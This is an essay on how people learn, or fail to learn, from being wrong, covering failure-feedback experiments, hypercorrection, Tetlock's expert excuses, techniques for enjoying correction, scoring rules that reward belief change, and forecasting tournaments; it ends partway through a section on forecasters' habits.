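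A small calculation shows why the settings matter. Suppose the old treatment is known to work half the time, and a new one works 51% of the time. In a batch of 100 patients, the new one will have fewer than 50 successes, and so look worse than the old one, about 38% of the time. If the new treatment works 60% of the time, this happens in about 2% of batches. When the difference is large, a misleading result is rare and the next batch will usually correct it, so there is little harm in everyone briefly believing it. A researcher comparing two nearly equal methods has more reason to be slow to accept a result.

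Popper thought that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never find out how strong their theories are. But a researcher can defend an idea by continuing to test it while admitting that it is probably wrong. She can say she has 33% credence in it and still spend another month on it if it would matter a great deal if true and few other people are working on it. She cannot reasonably keep her credence at 80% to justify spending the month.

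## What being proved wrong does to learning

A refutation helps only if the person takes it in, and students in Wason's experiment often kept testing a rule he had just rejected. Experiments on learning from mistakes seem to disagree. In some, people learn less from hearing "wrong" than from hearing "right", while in others they most readily correct the mistakes they felt surest about.

### Learning from "wrong" when there are only two answers

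The psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach reported five studies with 1,674 people in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019). In the version of their task that other researchers have used most, a person sees two symbols and guesses which one stands for an animal in an ancient script. The questions have no real answers, so the researchers decide at random whether to tell her she is right or wrong. She answers two more such questions and gets the same verdict each time. Later she sees the same pairs and has to say which symbol in each stands for a non-living object.

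Because each question has only two possible answers, hearing "wrong" gives her as much information as hearing "right". If the symbol she chose is not the animal, it must be the object, and the other symbol must be the animal. Yet people who were told they were right scored 80% on the later test, and people who were told they were wrong scored 59%. Guessing would give 50%. Among telemarketers who answered questions about customer service, the scores were 62% after "right" and 48% after "wrong", according to an article by Chicago Booth, the business school where Fishbach works. Across the studies, the gap was between 0.51 and 0.72 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. The gap persisted when people could earn a bonus ten times as large as their payment for taking part.

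Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach blame ego threat, the sense that an error reflects badly on oneself, and argue that people stop paying attention to protect their self-esteem. *You Think Failure is Hard?* reviews three findings that support this. People told their answer was wrong remembered fewer of their own answers a few minutes later than people who got no feedback. They also reported lower self-esteem than people told their answer was right, and this statistically accounted for some of the difference in learning. In the last study, half the participants watched someone else play and learned as much from that person's failures as from her successes.

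### Attempts to remove the effect

Other researchers soon found the same gap and looked for ways to close it. In *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) gave the symbol task to 520 people. Participants who could earn 50 cents for each right answer scored 88% after success and 52% after failure. Those who started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer, an equivalent payment, scored 79% and 70%. Showing people the correct answer also narrowed the gap, to 85% against 75%. The researchers concluded that both changes had eliminated the effect, because the remaining gaps were not statistically significant. But each comparison involved only 130 people, so it could easily have missed a real gap of ten points.

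*Learning from Failure with Self vs Task Focused Feedback* (Gok and Fyfe, 2022) compared "You answered this question incorrect!" with "The answer was incorrect!", which was meant to feel less personal. Among 203 students, failure feedback led to lower scores than success feedback with either wording. In a second experiment, 324 online workers also rated how much the task had undermined their self-esteem. The ratings were about 3 out of 5 in every group, including those told only that they were right. Ego threat did not explain the gap in learning, although the high ratings after success suggest that the question was a poor measure of ego threat.

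Gok and Fyfe later ran six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people, reported in *Learning from failure* (2024). The gap appeared again with both wordings, whether people expected the task to be easy or hard. It disappeared when the researchers used a task with a rule behind the answers and briefly explained the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, the people who had failed then learned new material better than those who had succeeded. The made-up symbols in the original task followed no rule, so people could not work out why they were wrong. Research is more like the task with a rule, since there is usually a reason why an idea failed.

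### A problem with the test

All these experiments with symbols may share a flaw. Spiller (2025), in *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)*, points out that people who learn nothing tend to answer consistently. Suppose someone guesses that the second symbol is the animal and ignores the feedback. When asked later which symbol is the object, she will probably choose the first. That answer earns a point if the researchers told her that her guess was right, but nothing if they told her it was wrong.

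To show how much this matters, Spiller gave 395 people the task without feedback, so they could not learn anything. Afterwards, he randomly labeled each person a success or a failure. The "successes" scored 86% and the "failures" 11%.

His model shows how equal learning can produce the original gap. Let λ be the chance that a person learns from the feedback, whether it is "right" or "wrong", and let ρ be the chance that she answers consistently when she has not learned. Then

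score after success = λ + (1 − λ)ρ
score after failure = λ + (1 − λ)(1 − ρ).

If λ is 50% and ρ is 70%, the scores are 85% and 65%. The two scores add up to 1 + λ, so anyone can calculate λ from published scores if, as the model assumes, both groups learned equally. The original scores of 80% and 59% would mean that people in both groups learned 39% of the answers. Keith and colleagues' scores would mean that showing the correct answer raised learning from 48% to 60%, and that the threat of losing money raised it from 40% to 49%. Both changes may therefore have helped people learn, even if people never learned less from failure than from success.

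Spiller also ran versions with feedback, using symbols that led people to repeat their first choice rather than switch. People then appeared to learn less from success than from failure, a reversal that losing attention after failure can't explain.

*Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures"* accepts that consistency explains the results of some experiments, but not the original ones. It argues that for consistency to explain those, people would have to stick to their first intuition rather than update on what they had just learned. But the consistency model assumes this only of people who didn't take in the feedback. Fishbach (2026) now says in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* that both the pull of one's first answer and the wish to avoid a threat play a role in the task, and are difficult to separate.

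The repeated findings therefore add little, since they come from the same test. The result for people who watched someone else also has another explanation, because an observer has made no guess of her own to be consistent with. The memory result is harder to dismiss because it concerns what people remembered choosing, though Spiller argues that a related problem can account for it. The experiments leave open whether people learn less from failure than from success when both carry the same information.

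### Confident errors

People correct errors they made with high confidence more readily than errors they made with low confidence, a finding called hypercorrection. Brady Butterfield and Janet Metcalfe found this in 2001 when they asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, showed them the correct answers and tested them again. The result is surprising because one would expect confident errors to be the hardest to correct. Later experiments have repeatedly found the same, including *“A” for Effort*, which compared the more confident half of each person's errors with the less confident half.

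Surprise is part of the explanation. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2006) played soft tones while people read the feedback. People missed more tones when the feedback contradicted their confidence, which suggests that the feedback was taking up their attention. Lisa Fazio and Elizabeth Marsh (2009) found that people remembered what surprising feedback looked like as well as what it said. Curiosity seems to play a part too. In experiments with trivia questions, Elisabeth Vogl and colleagues (2020) found that confident errors left people surprised, curious and confused, and that the more curious they were, the more they looked for further information.

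Prior knowledge also helps people correct confident errors. Someone who confidently gives Sydney as the capital of Australia has probably heard of Canberra, while someone who is guessing may not have. In 2011 Metcalfe and Bridgid Finn found that people were more likely to pick the correct answer on a second guess, before being told it, if their first answer was a confident error.

The correction may not last, and it does not depend on the new answer being true. Andrew Butler, Fazio and Marsh retested people a week later and still found hypercorrection. But people who had forgotten the correct answer were more likely to return to their old error if they had been confident in it. In one experiment in *Memory and truth*, researchers sometimes responded to an error with another falsehood. The more confident people had been in their own answer, the more often they adopted the new one, with a correlation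 of 0.40 for false answers and 0.26 for true ones.

### Why both findings can be true

Hypercorrection does not contradict the claim that people learn less from failure than from success, because the experiments compare different things.

| Comparison | Which leads to more learning? |
|---|---|
| Hearing "wrong" or hearing "right" after a guess | "Right", in the symbol task, but the test may be at fault |
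| Correcting a confident error or correcting a hesitant one | The confident error |
| Trying to answer before seeing the answer, or just reading question and answer | Trying first, even if the attempt is wrong |
| Making an error with feedback or without it | With feedback |

Suppose people remember 90% of the answers they got right, 70% of those they corrected after a confident error and 50% of those they corrected after a hesitant one. They would be learning less from failure than from success, and more from confident failure than from hesitant failure. On the third comparison in the table, Fishbach similarly argues that people learn less from failure than from success, but more from failure than from passive study. The last comparison comes from *Real-time cognitive-affective dynamics of failure feedback in a technology-based learning task*, in which learners on a computer-based task were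 more likely to get the next attempt right when they had received feedback on an error than when they had not.

The experiments also differ in what people know and feel. In the symbol task, people can't be confident because the symbols mean nothing to them, and after failure feedback they usually have to work out the correct answer themselves. In the trivia experiments, people have real beliefs, and the researchers tell them the correct answer. Keith and colleagues note that people who are purely guessing can't feel they should have known better, a feeling some researchers think is essential to an error.

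Like the participants in the trivia experiments, a researcher whose idea fails a test has a real belief, often a confident one. But she has no answer sheet, and the test itself may be wrong, so she can pay close attention to the failure and still conclude that it does not count.

### How experts explain away failed forecasts

Beginning in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists in world politics to make forecasts, such as whether the Soviet Communist Party would keep power, then went back to them when the outcome was known. In articles published in 1998 and 1999, he described seven "belief-system defenses", the arguments experts used to protect their theories after their forecasts had failed. The table illustrates them.

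| Defence | What an expert might say | When it is a fair point |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I said sanctions would work if every country joined, and some didn't." | She stated the condition in the forecast |
| An outside shock | "Nobody could have foreseen the assassination." | Her theory did not claim to cover such events |
| Almost right | "The coup very nearly succeeded." | She would also admit to being almost wrong after a narrow success |
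| Wrong only on timing | "It will still happen." | She lowers her credence for the time that has passed |
| Politics is unpredictable | "Nobody can forecast these things." | She says so after her successes too |
| The right mistake | "Better to overestimate the threat than to underestimate it." | It justifies a decision, but not the credence |
| The unlikely happened | "I only said 80%." | About one in five of her 80% forecasts fail |

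Experts whose forecasts had failed endorsed these arguments more than those whose forecasts had come true, and they mostly kept their confidence in the theories behind their forecasts. The 1998 article, subtitled "I was not almost wrong but I was almost right", shows that experts accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this helped defend a failed forecast, but rejected the idea when it challenged their theory of the past. Experts who preferred simple, settled explanations did both more often.

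Tetlock did not think the defences were always mistaken, and each can be partly right. Suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives a regime a 70% chance of falling within five years, and puts the other 20% on a rival theory that gives it a 10% chance. In 100 such cases, her theory would be right in 80, and the regime would survive in 24 of those. The rival theory would be right in 20, and the regime would survive in 18 of those. If the regime does survive, her confidence should therefore fall to 24/42, or 57%. She can still say that her theory is more likely right than not, but having been "wrong only on timing" does not justify staying at 80%.

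People without theories to protect may also make more allowance for bad luck than for good. In *Learning in a noisy world*, Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026) asked 200 people how often good strategies fail through bad luck and how often poor ones succeed through good luck. Unlucky failures seemed more common to 45% of them, and lucky successes to 36%. The average estimates were almost identical, at 33% and 32%, so this is weak evidence. In another pilot study, 412 people read the same message asking a seller for a discount. Those told it had worked thought they could learn more from it than did those told it had failed. Such beliefs would encourage the habit of checking the equipment only after a failure.

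### Good news and bad news

Some researchers claim more generally that people update more on good news than on bad. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan (2011) asked people to estimate their chances of suffering various misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery. The researchers then told them the average risk for people like them and asked again. People changed their estimates more when the average was lower than they had guessed than when it was higher. In the same year, David Eil and Justin Rao published experiments in which people learned how they ranked against others in intelligence and attractiveness. People updated roughly as probability theory requires when the news was good, but responded less when it was bad.

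Punit Shah, Adam Harris and colleagues (2016) argued that the first result comes from the method. A non-smoker might think that the average person has a 15% risk of a lung disease and that her own risk is 5%. The researchers tell her that the average is 10%, and they count this as bad news because it is higher than her 5%. For her it is good news, because the average is lower than she thought. If she sensibly lowers her own estimate a little, she appears to be rejecting bad news. Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that people who update perfectly can appear biased, and they found no evidence of optimistic updating in five experiments of their own.

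Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 with further tests in which the bias remained. Jason Burton and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for events that are neither good nor bad, where wishful thinking should have no effect. The results on intelligence are also in dispute. Alexander Coutts (2019) compared news about people's own abilities, news about money and news that did not matter to them. People departed from probability theory in similar ways in all three cases, so he cautioned against attributing these departures to a wish to feel good.

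Nobody has settled the question, and most of these experiments concern personal risks rather than ideas, so they are weak evidence that researchers reject refutations because being refuted hurts.

### What a technique would have to change

A technique for responding better to refutation could target attention, the sense of threat or the excuses people make. The evidence is most consistent for attention. Surprise helps people correct their errors, and so does being clear about the right answer. In a variant of the symbol task, people learned more when Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach added a message to the failure feedback pointing out that the other answer must be correct.

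People can miss the value of bad news even when their self-esteem is not involved. In another of Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach's games, three boxes contain a gain of 80 cents, a gain of 20 cents and a loss of 1 cent. Before choosing one to open, a player may find out where either the 20 cents or the loss is. A player who knows where the loss is can avoid it and win 50 cents on average. A player who knows where the 20 cents is does best to open one of the other two boxes, which wins about 40 cents on average. About a third of players chose to find the 20 cents, although nobody had failed at anything, so a technique that only soothed people would not have helped them.

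Reducing the threat is harder to justify as a way to improve learning, since softer wording failed and the original evidence for ego threat is in doubt. Threat may do more harm to persistence. In *Social comparison threat and coping*, people who received more threatening comparisons with others felt worse, rated doing well as less important and were less committed to doing well on similar tasks in future. Criticism may discourage experienced people less. In a study that Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach review, members of a student environmental club became more likely to donate to environmental causes after their recycling was criticized, while other students donated less. Making correction pleasant might keep beginners in research long enough to learn from being corrected.

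The excuse matters most for experts. Tetlock's specialists knew what had happened and could discuss it at length, so more attention would not have been enough. Even a cheerful expert could use every defence on Tetlock's list. The remedy is to limit the excuses before the result is known. If the expert in the example had written down the 70%, the 10% and the five years in advance, she could still have said that her theory was wrong only on timing, but she would have had to lower her confidence in it to 57%.

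## Techniques for making correction feel like a gain

Most techniques for enjoying correction are meant to change how it feels, and the people who recommend them have usually tried them only on themselves. Psychologists have run experiments on two similar techniques, encouraging people to make errors and telling them to seek discomfort.

### Rehearsing with a friend

The most detailed procedure comes from *How to enjoy being wrong* (2011), by a man who attended a rationality training camp that year. He drafted it on the camp's blog and later posted it to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning better. He used to look for coins at the till because he thought cashiers liked round amounts. A friend argued that this wastes the cashier's time, holds up other customers, and is pointless because cashiers are better at making change. He stopped doing it, but he never conceded the point in that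 argument, and the memory felt bad.

On the camp's application form, he had to describe a time when he had changed a policy. He chose the coins, and this time he remembered the episode with pleasure, because he now saw it as a case of bad reasoning that he had learned to spot. He then imagined himself back in the argument, still wanting to defend his habit after hearing a convincing case against it, and learned what rationalising feels like. At the camp, participants practised rationalising a position, admitting it and working out the right answer, and they applauded people who caught themselves rationalising.

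His exercise for others needs a close friend, ideally one the participant has had many frustrating arguments with. The participant spends ten minutes listing arguments that never reached agreement, and ten more listing occasions when she was probably rationalising. She tells the friend about one of these occasions and explains why her arguments were excuses, and the friend gives her a hug or a high-five. She can also admit her real motive, such as wanting to look clever. Finally, she rehearses sentences such as "When I notice I've updated, say 'I was wrong' out loud", and asks for a high-five whenever she does so.

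Rewarding people with high-fives for admitting they were wrong should teach them to associate the admission with pleasure instead of embarrassment. But the man who proposed the high-fives never tried them. He thinks he learned without them because he already had a strong desire to be right, and guesses that they would help people who lack it.

One LessWrong commenter objected that advice based on one person's life suits only people like the author, and asked for published research or at least an informal survey. Another thought the story was worth telling but wanted to hear about a tangible benefit. Both objections are fair. The author reports catching himself rationalising about once every two days, which suggests that he notices it more, but not that his beliefs became more accurate.

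Some of the sentences could even do harm. Two of them tell the person to ask, when someone else states a position or seems upset, whether that other person might be rationalising. This gives her a ready reason to dismiss a critic.

### Treating a flaw as a cheap improvement

Another LessWrong writer suggests thinking of a newly found flaw as good news. An ambitious person has usually used up the easy ways of improving and can only work harder for small gains. But she reached her present level in spite of the flaw, so finding it takes away none of her skills, and correcting it may bring a large gain for little effort. For example, a researcher who discovers that she has misread a common statistical test for years can learn the right reading in an afternoon. The writer advises picturing how much better things will go afterwards.

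This works best for flaws that are easy to fix and have done no lasting harm. The writer's exception is someone who misjudged the dangers of radiation and has already received a dose. A researcher may also have built years of work on her mistake, and she won't get those years back by adopting a better method.

One reader replied that if he is wrong, he would rather be shown, but when he doesn't know whether he is wrong, he would rather turn out to be right. These preferences are consistent. The researcher with the 80% idea can hope that it passes its test, because she would then be surer of it and expect a better score. If it fails, she can still be glad that she ran the test. Her hope does damage only if it stops her from running the test or accepting the result.

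The closest experiments on this technique are studies of error management training, which psychologists first used to teach people software. The trainer explains the basics, sets difficult tasks and gives no further help, so learners inevitably make mistakes. The trainer also repeats slogans such as "The more errors you make, the more you learn!" Comparison groups either follow step-by-step instructions that prevent mistakes or explore freely without the slogans.

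Keith and Frese, in *Effectiveness of Error Management Training*, combined 24 studies of 2,183 people. Learners who had error management training outperformed the comparison group by 0.44 standard deviations on average, which puts a typical one ahead of about 67% of that group. The advantage was 0.80 on tasks unlike those in the training, where a memorised procedure is little use. But the results varied widely. In one study of an electronic search task, people who followed step-by-step instructions did better than those who had error management training by 0.75. In a study of decision-making, people told to avoid errors did better by 0.50.

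Much of the advantage of error management training probably comes from exploring rather than from the cheerful attitude to errors. *Self-regulatory processes in error management training* analyzed 23 studies and found an advantage of 0.65 standard deviations over guided training, but only 0.21 over training that was equally unguided and left out the encouraging instructions. The second comparison isolates the effect of the encouragement, which puts a typical learner ahead of about 58% of those who trained without it. That gain is small but may be worth having for a few sentences of instruction.

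The slogans may help by keeping people calm. In *Self-Regulation in Error Management Training*, an experiment in which 55 students learned a computer program, the training's benefit came from students controlling their emotions better and doing more planning and checking of their own progress. Neither requires enjoying errors. The students had no theory of their own at stake, so a researcher whose favourite idea has failed an ambiguous test may find it much harder to stay calm.

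### Admitting the whole error at once

Eliezer Yudkowsky advises people to admit a large mistake all at once. His essay on the importance of saying "oops", which *Seq Rerun The Importance of Saying Oops* dates to August 2007, uses the energy company Enron as a warning. By his account, Enron's executives never concluded that a failed idea had been a mistake from the beginning. After each catastrophe, they regretted that such a good idea had not worked out, then asked how to hide the problem on the balance sheet.

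Looking back on a large error of his own, Yudkowsky saw that he had admitted as little as possible at each step. He thinks people who say "I was right in principle" correct one detail and keep the rest of the mistake, and that admitting a fundamental error gives them a reason to look for everything else that depends on it. He also thinks one large loss hurts less than many small ones, though he offers no evidence for this.

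Conceding slowly makes a researcher less accurate. Suppose the idea with 80% credence fails three independent tests, each as good as the one in the earlier example. The researcher's credence should fall to 33%, then 6%, then less than 1%. If she gives up only ten points each time, because it is only one result, she will still be at 50% after the third failure. Her expected Brier score will then be 0.50, compared with about 0.02 if she had updated fully.

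Small concessions are correct, however, when the evidence is weak. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) reports that people move too far on weak evidence and not far enough on strong evidence. Saying "oops" helps people respond to strong evidence, but saying it after every minor setback will make their overreactions to weak evidence worse. Readers discussing Yudkowsky's essay struggled to name anyone who had recognised a large mistake too early, but the doctors who stopped looking for stomach bacteria after 1954 are one example. They gave up a correct idea largely because of a single study.

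Yudkowsky calls admitting error painful and does not ask people to enjoy it. He also warns against becoming proud of it, because it is better to be right the first time. One reader who wondered how to teach the habit suggested imagining that someone who already knows the answer is watching, so that one would be embarrassed to take longer than necessary. That would motivate people with embarrassment, which the friend's high-five is meant to remove.

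### Practising where one is outclassed

Buck Shlegeris used organic chemistry to practise being wrong. He told Clearer Thinking that experts in the subject are easy to find and think several steps ahead of him, so he could not fool himself into thinking he had a point. He thinks people need to remember what it is like to be obviously wrong, and that those who lack this skill when they need it can waste their lives.

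Spencer Greenberg, the host, said most people would find the exercise unpleasant and asked why Shlegeris enjoyed it. Shlegeris doubted that it was enjoyable "per se", then called it "somewhat enjoyable" and compared it to a conversation so awkward that it becomes funny.

He is more interested in whether good reasoning depends on tolerating pain. He thinks people who will not tolerate discomfort gradually collect false beliefs that would be painful to give up. He can forgive himself for filing his taxes late, but he is constantly on guard against becoming too afraid to write down his thoughts and let others criticise them. If he is right, people may not need to enjoy correction as long as they can bear it.

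Greenberg gets similar practice by posting essays on Facebook, where experts occasionally criticize one heavily, as some philosophers did with an essay he wrote about philosophy. The experience has changed how he feels, and before posting he now asks himself whether it will happen again and looks for flaws in his argument.

Woolley and Fishbach (2022), in *Motivating Personal Growth by Seeking Discomfort*, tested whether an instruction can make discomfort motivating. They ran five experiments with 2,163 adults and asked some of them to take discomfort as a sign of progress. *Embracing Discomfort Can Open Our Minds to New Ideas*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that among 557 students of improvised theatre, those who got this instruction took more risks in an exercise and stayed the centre of attention for longer. It also describes a version about politics, run with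 600 Americans before the 2020 presidential election. Both Democrats and Republicans were more motivated to read news from the other party's side when they were encouraged to embrace discomfort.

The instruction made a difference only where people felt some discomfort. It increased interest in articles about the pandemic but not in articles about making coffee. In the experiment about gun violence, simply telling people to try to feel uncomfortable worked as well as telling them that discomfort meant they were learning.

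Wanting to read the other side's news is a step towards finding out that one is wrong, but these experiments measured motivation, so they don't show whether anyone's opinions became more accurate. Woolley and Fishbach also warn, according to Chicago Booth, that emotional pain can be a signal to take care of one's mental health, much as a sharp pain can be a signal to stop exercising.

Organic chemistry may also be too easy a place to practise, because nobody expects an AI researcher to know it and he loses little by getting it wrong. In a harder version, Shlegeris shows private drafts to clever people who disagree with him and criticise him severely. He calls this a good time but very hard.

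### Saying "58%" instead of "right"

Annie Duke, who left a psychology PhD programme for poker and won $4 million (Amstat News, 2026), thinks people find correction painful partly because they treat beliefs as either right or wrong. According to Derek Sivers's notes on her 2018 book *Thinking in Bets*, such people have two choices when they meet contrary evidence: go from thinking themselves completely right to thinking themselves completely wrong, or discredit the evidence. Because being wrong feels bad, they discredit the evidence.

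Someone who has stated a probability can say "I was 58% but now I'm 46%", which Duke thinks feels much less bad than admitting she was wrong. Stating a number also makes it easier for other people to correct her, because they can add what they know without contradicting her.

Duke recommends two phrases to go with the numbers. The first is "Wanna bet?", which people ask themselves to review what they know and how they know it. The second is "I'm so excited, I changed my mind." In GQ's *A Former Poker Pro Shares Her Secret to Making Smarter Decisions*, Duke imagines people agreeing to say this to someone whenever they learn something that changes their mind.

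In *Redefining Wrong in Poker, Politics, and Beyond*, Duke describes dealing at a charity tournament. She told the crowd that one player had a 76% chance of winning and the other 24%. When the 24% hand won, a man shouted that she was wrong, and she replied that 24% is not zero. A few hands later an 18% hand won, and the same man called out, "Look, it was the 18 percent!"

Duke accepts that if losing a bet does not show she was wrong, winning one does not show she was right, so she has to give up the pleasure of having been right. She thinks this is worthwhile because losses hurt about twice as much as equal gains please. Her method would therefore make a correction feel neutral rather than pleasant, apart from the excited announcement.

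The man in the crowd learned something true, but it could easily become an excuse. Duke knew the odds because the players had turned their cards face up. Political experts can't calculate the odds that way, and "I only said 80%" is one of the defences Tetlock's specialists used after their forecasts failed. Duke recognises that redefining "wrong" is easiest when the chances are known. When they aren't, a person needs a record of many forecasts to tell whether a failed 80% forecast was unlucky or mistaken.

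Describing a correction as a small shift can also encourage people to make it too small. A move from 58% to 46% is right if the evidence was about 1.6 times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true. In the 80% example, the test fails 80% of wrong ideas and 10% of right ones, so a failure is eight times as likely if the idea is wrong. Evidence that strong should take a person from 58% to 15%, which she could still call a shift, though it would feel much more like being wrong.

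### Keeping beliefs out of one's identity

Duke also thinks people resist correction because their beliefs show which group they belong to, so they can lose companions by changing one. The programmer and investor Paul Graham suggests in *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009) that people should make as few things as possible part of their identity. He noticed that online discussions of religion turn into quarrels while discussions of baking do not. He decided this was not because religious and political questions lack definite answers, since some political questions have them and people quarrel about those too.

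Graham thinks people cannot argue fruitfully about something that has become part of their identity. A discussion of a recent battle goes wrong if citizens of the countries involved take part, but a discussion of a Bronze Age battle would avoid this problem because nobody would know which side to be on. Similarly, programmers who identify with a language will fight over it, although other people can discuss its merits sensibly. He therefore advises people not to think of themselves as an X at all, which goes further than thinking of themselves as an X who tolerates Ys.

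For a researcher, this would mean treating a theory as something she studies rather than something she stands for. Eccles had done the opposite with the electrical theory of inhibition, which he called his dream child. Graham allows that "scientist" may be a harmless label because it commits a person only to following the evidence. He compares the label to a sign in a cupboard saying that the cupboard must be kept empty.

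Graham argues from discussions he has seen, and he doesn't explain how someone can drop a label she already has. One LessWrong critic replied that a small identity comes best as a by-product of other good mental habits, and warned against aiming for it directly. Attachment can also help people take criticism. The student environmentalists who donated more after criticism of their recycling were presumably attached to the cause, not to the belief that they recycled well.

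"Someone who enjoys being wrong" is also a label. It does not commit a person to any particular belief, but she can live up to it only by being wrong and admitting it, so she has a reason to change her mind even when the evidence does not call for it.

### When changing one's mind earns the reward

The high-five for saying "I was wrong" and the excited announcement both reward changing your mind. The following invented example shows how such a reward can make forecasts worse.

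Suppose someone has credence q in a claim and will soon learn whether it is true. She states a probability p, which need not equal q, and a judge gives her a Brier score. The judge also awards a bonus of r points for each unit that she moves when she learns the truth, where one unit is the whole distance from 0% to 100%. Because a low Brier score is good, the judge subtracts the bonus from it. If the claim is true she moves from p to 1, a distance of 1 − p. If it is false she moves from p to 0, a distance of p. Her expected total is therefore

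2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p² − r[q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p].

As p changes, the slope of this total is 4(p − q) − r(1 − 2q). The total is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

p = q − r(2q − 1)/4.

With no bonus, r is 0 and her best report is her real credence. Any bonus of less than 4 points gives her a reason to report something closer to 50%, because a confident person who is usually right changes her credence only a little when she learns the truth. The table shows what happens if her real credence is 80%.

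| Bonus per unit of movement (r) | Her best report (p) | Expected Brier score before the bonus | Expected movement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.32 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 74% | 0.33 | 36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.04 | 68 |

A bonus of 0.4 does little harm. With a bonus of 2, the formula gives 50% whatever q is, so other people learn nothing from her forecasts. With a bonus of 4, she does best by stating the opposite of what she believes.

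Real people do not award themselves 0.4 points for changing their minds, and few would deliberately distort a forecast to enjoy a bigger surprise. But someone who has learned to enjoy being corrected could do something similar without noticing, by keeping her stated views vague or provisional so that she can always revise them.

Changes in credence are a healthy sign only when they leave a person less uncertain on average. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* shows that if a person updates correctly, her average squared change in credence equals the average fall in her uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a credence p is p(1 − p). In the 80% example, the test moves the researcher to 95% or 33%, and her average squared change is 0.069. Her uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.160 to 0.091.

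Now suppose a clever objection moves her from 80% to 50%, and the next day she finds the answer to it and returns to 80%. Her squared changes add up to 0.18, but she is as uncertain as when she began. This can happen to anyone occasionally, but a person who keeps doing it is overreacting. A reward for movement would give her more for those two days than for a typical result from a good test.

### What to reward instead

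Rewarding improvement would be just as bad. If the judge compares a forecaster's final Brier score with her first one, the forecaster gains by making her first forecast as poor as possible. The judge should score each forecast separately, so that the forecaster always has a reason to report her real credence.

Many beliefs are never scored for accuracy, or are scored only after years. A researcher can still reward herself for running a test that might count against her idea, and give herself the same reward whether the idea passes or fails. Because the reward doesn't depend on the forecast she states beforehand, it gives her no reason to distort that forecast. To avoid rewarding worthless tests, she can write down in advance how much each possible result would change her mind, and reward only the tests that could change it.

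Organisations also tend to reward the wrong thing, as Duke, Andreessen and Chokshi (2019) discuss in *Innovating in Bets*. Duke's example is a property investment firm whose model predicts the value of a building. If the appraisal comes in 10% below the prediction, everyone meets to find out what went wrong. If it comes in 10% above, nobody does, although the model missed by the same amount. She recommends that people state forecasts in advance, judge them by how close they came, and investigate surprises in both directions. She also recommends deciding in advance what would make them revisit a forecast, so that one bad customer does not cause a company to abandon its plan.

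Duke also wants people to ask after a loss whether they should have bet more. The investor Marc Andreessen says he has never heard anyone suggest this. Duke gives the example of a poker hand in which she is the favourite and bets the most she thinks her opponent will accept. He accepts so quickly that she realises he would have accepted more. A lucky card then wins him the pot, but she would have misjudged him even if she had won.

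In *Reward Good Bets That Had Bad Outcomes*, Neel Nanda applies similar advice to his own anxiety. Even trivial failures trouble him, such as recommending a book someone has already read, and his instinct is to think harder and act only when he is sure of success. Following that instinct would make him miss many bets worth taking. He finds he is less anxious about a bad outcome if he focuses on whether the action was a good bet.

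The friend in the 2011 exercise could adopt the same rule by giving one high-five when the researcher writes down the test and the two credences it could lead to, and another when the researcher moves to the credence that matches the result. The researcher would earn the second high-five whether her credence rose to 95% or fell to 33%. If an objection justified a change of only two percentage points, she would earn it for making that change.

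## Scored forecasts and the habit of frequent updating

Few people have a friend who will check every change in their credences, but entrants in a forecasting tournament have theirs scored. The organisers ask everyone the same questions about future events, entrants answer with probabilities, and the organisers calculate each entrant's error once the outcomes are known.

### How a tournament keeps score

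Most of the evidence comes from a competition that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. University teams recruited forecasters and competed to predict world events most accurately. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers led with Philip Tetlock, who had earlier collected experts' excuses for failed forecasts. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit the victory to training, incentives for careful reasoning, teams made up of the best forecasters and better ways of combining forecasts.

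Scored questions rule out some excuses in advance. If the question is whether Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by 1 May 2020, an expert who thinks his fall is only a matter of time can't excuse a wrong forecast by saying she just got the timing wrong, because the date is part of the question. She can still say "I only said 80%" about a single question, but a season of forecasts gives her a record long enough to check that excuse.

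Forecasters could revise their answers whenever they liked. The organisers carried each forecast forward from day to day until the forecaster changed it, gave it a Brier score for every day, and averaged the scores. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of Assad's departure at 25% for sixty days, 45% for thirty days and 9% for the last thirty, and he stays. Her daily scores are 0.125, 0.405 and 0.016, which average 0.17 over the whole period. If she had gone from 25% to 9% on day sixty, her average would have been 0.07. If she had never revised, it would have been 0.125. Outdated forecasts and mistaken revisions both worsen her average every day until she replaces them.

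The organisers gave a forecaster the average score of the others in her group for any question she skipped and for any day before her first forecast on a question, so she could improve her ranking by answering wherever she thought she could beat the average. Forecasters could see their scores and ranks throughout the season. Those who answered at least 25 questions received a gift certificate worth $150 or $250, regardless of accuracy. The top 2% in each season became "superforecasters" and worked together in small teams the following year. Unlike the invented bonus for changing one's mind, these rules rewarded a revision only if it brought the forecast closer to the truth.

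In the main study of how the tournament's forecasters changed their minds, the average participant answered 113 questions, and half the questions closed within 81 days. Participants regularly received a score for how wrong they had been. The tournament can show what accurate people do with their credences but not whether they like being corrected, because the researchers didn't ask them.

### What accurate forecasters do

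That study, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), examined 481 questions and a core sample of 515 forecasters, each of whom had revised a forecast on at least ten questions. They worked alone and could not see one another's answers. The researchers measured three habits, which they illustrated with a forecaster who starts at 25% on the Assad question, later re-enters 25%, then moves to 45% and finally to 9%.

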